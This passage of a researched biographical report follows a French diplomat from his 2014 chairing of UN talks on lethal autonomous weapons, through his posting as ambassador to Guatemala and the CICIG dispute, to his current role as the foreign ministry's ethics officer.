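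The list was also geographically narrow. Heyns, from the University of Pretoria, was the only speaker from an African institution, and none came from Latin America, China, India or Russia. In his talk, he asked for more women and more people from the global South.

The first legal panel was lopsided too. Melzer, Waxman and Sassòli all argued that existing law could deal with autonomous weapons, and Waxman called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that other legal experts disagreed. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". Heyns gave a different view the next morning, but by then most of the debate on the law of war was over. This imbalance probably mattered more to the substance of the talks than any wording in the report.

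Campaigners didn't turn against the chair over these complaints. In the *Closing statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), Frank Sauer thanked the French ambassador for an "excellent meeting" with renowned experts. The campaign mainly wanted to keep the talks going, and it had a seat in the room with its own nameplate.

### The handover

Simon-Michel presented the results to the annual meeting in November 2014, which Henczel chaired. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* (2014) lists him first among the speakers on LAWS, as chair of the experts, and lists France separately. The French delegation asked for more work on the law and on what "autonomy" meant. Most delegations that spoke wanted to continue the talks. The United States saw value in further discussion, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement at the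 Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014), while Russia seriously doubted that continuing was wise.

The parties agreed to meet again for up to five days, from 13 to 17 April 2015, although the campaign had asked for weeks of work in a more formal group. The decision, which Reaching Critical Will (2014) reproduced, repeated Simon-Michel's mandate almost word for word, including the phrase about emerging technologies and the provision making the chair personally responsible for the report.

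Biontino, who had run the technical session, chaired the 2015 meeting and, according to UNODA, the third meeting in April 2016. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2017). Its mandate again referred to emerging technologies in the area of LAWS. The group was still working ten years later. The parties scheduled two sessions for 2026 and a Review Conference from 16 to 20 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Before the conference, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked whether states would use it to launch treaty negotiations.

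## What posts has he held since Geneva?

Simon-Michel went from Geneva to Guatemala, where he was ambassador from 2015 to the summer of 2018. In April 2023 he became acting ethics officer at the foreign ministry in Paris, and he has been its full ethics officer since September 2023. It is not known what he did in the nearly five years between leaving Guatemala and joining the ethics office.

### Ambassador to Guatemala

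The dates 2015 to 2018 come from OpenSanctions, whose entry on him is unreliable in other respects. A ministry list of serving ambassadors, updated on 13 August 2018, supports the end date by showing that his successor, Jean-François Charpentier, took up the post on 7 August (Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères, 2018).

The date he started in Guatemala is less certain. Simon-Michel's Geneva term ended in July 2015, and his successor, Alice Guitton, took up her post on 17 August. New French ambassadors started work in El Salvador, the Dominican Republic and Honduras between 3 August and 12 September, so he probably reached Guatemala City around the same time. An earlier edition of the ministry's list, or the decree appointing him, would give the exact date.

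Moving from Geneva to Guatemala was not a step down in rank, though it may look like one. Guitton and Charpentier both held the same grade as Simon-Michel, and every French ambassador in Central America in August 2018 was a *conseiller*. The work was very different. In Geneva he had led a small team of specialists on one subject, whereas an ambassador to a country is responsible for political relations, trade, help for French citizens, culture and security, as well as the embassy's money and buildings.

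The French presence in Guatemala is small. About 960 French nationals are on the embassy's register, according to the Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères' *France and Guatemala* (2026). The country has a French school, and the Alliance Française teaches French in three cities. France runs its regional cooperation projects from Costa Rica. Trade between the two countries was 137 million euros in 2022, and the largest French investor is Perenco, a Franco-British company and Guatemala's biggest oil operator. These figures are more recent than Simon-Michel's term, but the scale was probably similar then.

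France and Guatemala had fairly frequent political contact while he was there. Jimmy Morales became president of Guatemala in January 2016. That April, Morales and his foreign minister received Jean-Pierre Bel, President François Hollande's personal envoy for Latin America and the Caribbean, during Bel's three-day visit.

Morales visited France from 8 to 11 June 2017. He met President Emmanuel Macron, then less than a month in office, as well as the economy and interior ministers, the Senate's president and the mayor of Paris. Morales brought his ministers of foreign affairs, finance and the economy, which suggests he was seeking trade and investment. The two countries' foreign ministers also held consultations that year, one of only three such rounds listed in the Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères' *Political and Economic relations* (2026). In September Paula Forteza, who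 represented French citizens in Latin America and the Caribbean in the Assemblée nationale, spent five days in Guatemala to meet the French community.

An ambassador normally helps prepare visits like these and accompanies the guests. But the ministry's summaries don't mention Simon-Michel, so his part in the visits is unknown.

### The dispute over the anti-corruption commission

Eleven weeks after Morales left Paris, the French embassy publicly criticised a decision he had made about the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG in Spanish). Guatemala's congress had approved this UN-backed body in 2007 under strong international pressure. Its foreign experts helped local authorities investigate organised crime and government corruption, according to the Associated Press' *AP EXPLICA* (2017).

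CICIG had already helped to bring down President Otto Pérez Molina, who resigned and went to jail in September 2015, around the time Simon-Michel arrived. Morales then won the presidency on a promise to fight corruption. In August 2017 the commission targeted Morales himself. Two days after a request to lift Morales's immunity over alleged campaign irregularities was announced, he ordered the commission's head, the Colombian lawyer Iván Velásquez, out of the country, according to *Presidente de Guatemala mete a su país en una crisis* (Pérez and Sherman, 2017). The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights objected that Morales had given no grounds for this (IACHR, 2017). Guatemala's highest court suspended the expulsion.

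The French embassy responded on the day of the order, 27 August, in a joint statement with the embassies of Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, and the European Union's delegation. The missions praised Velásquez's work, regretted the decision to expel him and warned that it "damages CICIG's ability to fulfil its mandate" (British Embassy, 2017). They also promised to keep working with Guatemala against corruption.

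The statement was polite but clearly supported CICIG. The missions didn't name Morales or threaten consequences. Acting together also made it harder for him to retaliate against any one of them.

Simon-Michel was ambassador at the time, so he almost certainly approved the French signature, and he would normally have cleared it with Paris. Because no individual ambassador signed the text, it is better evidence of French policy than of his own views. Velásquez stayed on for the time being. Morales announced at the end of August 2018 that he would not renew CICIG's mandate, and the commission closed a year later, by which time Charpentier was ambassador.

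### The gap from 2018 to 2023

Simon-Michel did not move straight to another embassy. He is not on the August 2018 list of ambassadors, which also covers France's missions to international organisations. The list shows no ambassador in Nigeria, Gabon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda or at the Holy See, so he could have gone to one of those embassies later. OpenSanctions gives no post for him after Guatemala, but its entry has too many gaps for that to mean much.

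The ministry's inspectorate, which checks how embassies and departments are run, would have been a natural next step. Experienced diplomats usually join it for a few years. Five people on the August 2018 list of ambassadors were working there by May 2022, including Kareen Rispal, who had moved from the embassy in Ottawa to head the inspectorate.

The Inspection générale des affaires étrangères' *Rapport d'activité 2021* does not list Simon-Michel among the inspectorate's members on 1 May 2022. The *Rapport d'activité 2022* does not list him on 1 May 2023 either, but he was already acting ethics officer by then, so only the first list is relevant to the gap. That list doesn't rule out a spell at the inspectorate between 2018 and 2021.

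He could also have worked in one of the ministry's departments in Paris, or on secondment elsewhere. He still held his diplomatic rank in April 2023, so he hadn't left the corps. He was probably already in Paris by then, because ministries tend to give acting posts to people close at hand.

### Ethics officer

On 6 April 2023 the Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères put Simon-Michel in charge of the ethics office until it could name a new permanent holder. On 30 August it appointed him to the permanent post, starting 1 September.

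An organisation chart from the Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères dated 8 January 2026 still lists him there. On 1 July 2026 the ministry renewed his appointment from 1 September, at his own request. The decisions don't specify the length of his term. Since the renewal took effect three years after his first full appointment, the term is probably three years, in which case the current one would end in August 2029.

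A ministerial order of 4 September 2017 created the office. A month later its first holder met staff representatives, and the union CFDT-MAE published an account of what he told them. The ministry already had an ethics committee, dating from 2006, but individual employees could not take their problems to it. The new officer would advise anyone who asked, from the most senior diplomats to staff hired locally by embassies. He would also cover the agency that runs French schools abroad.

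Most of the job is giving confidential advice. French law gives every public employee the right to consult an ethics officer about professional duties, such as avoiding conflicts of interest. A diplomat might ask whether to accept a gift, or what to do when a relative's company bids for an embassy contract. Officials usually resolve a conflict of interest by withdrawing from the decision. For example, the ministry's ethics guide requires anyone with a personal interest in a consultancy contract to step aside and have this recorded with the secretary general, the ministry's top civil servant. The ministry added that rule in 2022, before Simon-Michel took over.

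Since 2020, ethics officers have also helped check moves to the private sector. If a manager seriously doubts that a new job is compatible with an employee's work over the previous three years, the manager must ask the ethics officer for an opinion. If the doubt remains after that, the case goes to the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique, the national body that oversees the integrity of public officials. For the most senior posts, the ministry consults that body directly.

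The ethics officer has also received reports from whistleblowers since January 2018. The first ethics officer told the unions that the procedure had to protect both the person making a report and the person accused. He also planned to warn staff that they could face disciplinary or criminal penalties if they ignored the conditions for reporting. A 2022 decree, which the ministry cites in all three decisions on Simon-Michel, tightened the rules. The ministry must acknowledge a report within seven working days and, within three months after that, tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do. Whistleblowers can now also go straight to an outside authority.

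The officer receives reports but doesn't investigate them. When the ministry suspects harassment, fraud or corruption, the secretary general can order an inquiry by the inspectorate, whose staff interview witnesses and establish the facts. The administration then decides on any disciplinary action. The officer can influence these decisions through advice, but doesn't make them.

Under the 2017 plans, the officer would also advise on *laïcité*, the French principle that public servants must be neutral on religion, and would run a support line for staff if the ministry obtained an official label for equality between women and men. The ministry later had a unit called *Tolérance zéro*, which took complaints about harassment, but it is unclear whether Simon-Michel is responsible for it.

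### How independent is the office?

CFDT-MAE welcomed the office in 2017 but doubted how much it could achieve. A draft of the national decree on ethics officers had mentioned their independence, but the final text required only that they be senior enough to do the job effectively. The union was reassured because the ministry had placed its officer alongside the secretary general. It still asked whether anyone would publish the officer's opinions or follow them up, and said that staff sometimes needed courage to report wrongdoing.

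These worries were reasonable. The ministry appoints the officer from among its own diplomats, and the same official, the director-general for administration, signed all three decisions on Simon-Michel. An insider understands embassy life and is easier for colleagues to approach, but may have to advise on people he has worked with for decades. The first holder had a panel of three volunteers, including a judge, which gave him some outside expertise. It is unknown whether Simon-Michel has a similar panel. The union was writing more than five years before he took over, so its criticisms were not about his work.

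There is little else to judge that work by. The appointment decisions and the organisation chart show that he holds the post, but not how many people consult him or what he tells them. The tasks set in 2017 included keeping the ethics guide up to date, so he may well have contributed to later revisions. It is unclear whether he has signed any guidance or annual reports.

### Public statements on disarmament

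It is also unclear whether Simon-Michel has spoken or written publicly about autonomous weapons or disarmament since he left Geneva in 2015. Neither of his known posts since then required him to. On the January 2026 chart, those subjects belong to the directorate where he was deputy in 2008, which now has separate units for nuclear disarmament and arms control.

Serving French officials must also show restraint when expressing opinions in public, and an ethics officer has more reason than most to respect that rule. Any silence since 2015 would not mean he had lost interest in the subject or changed his mind.
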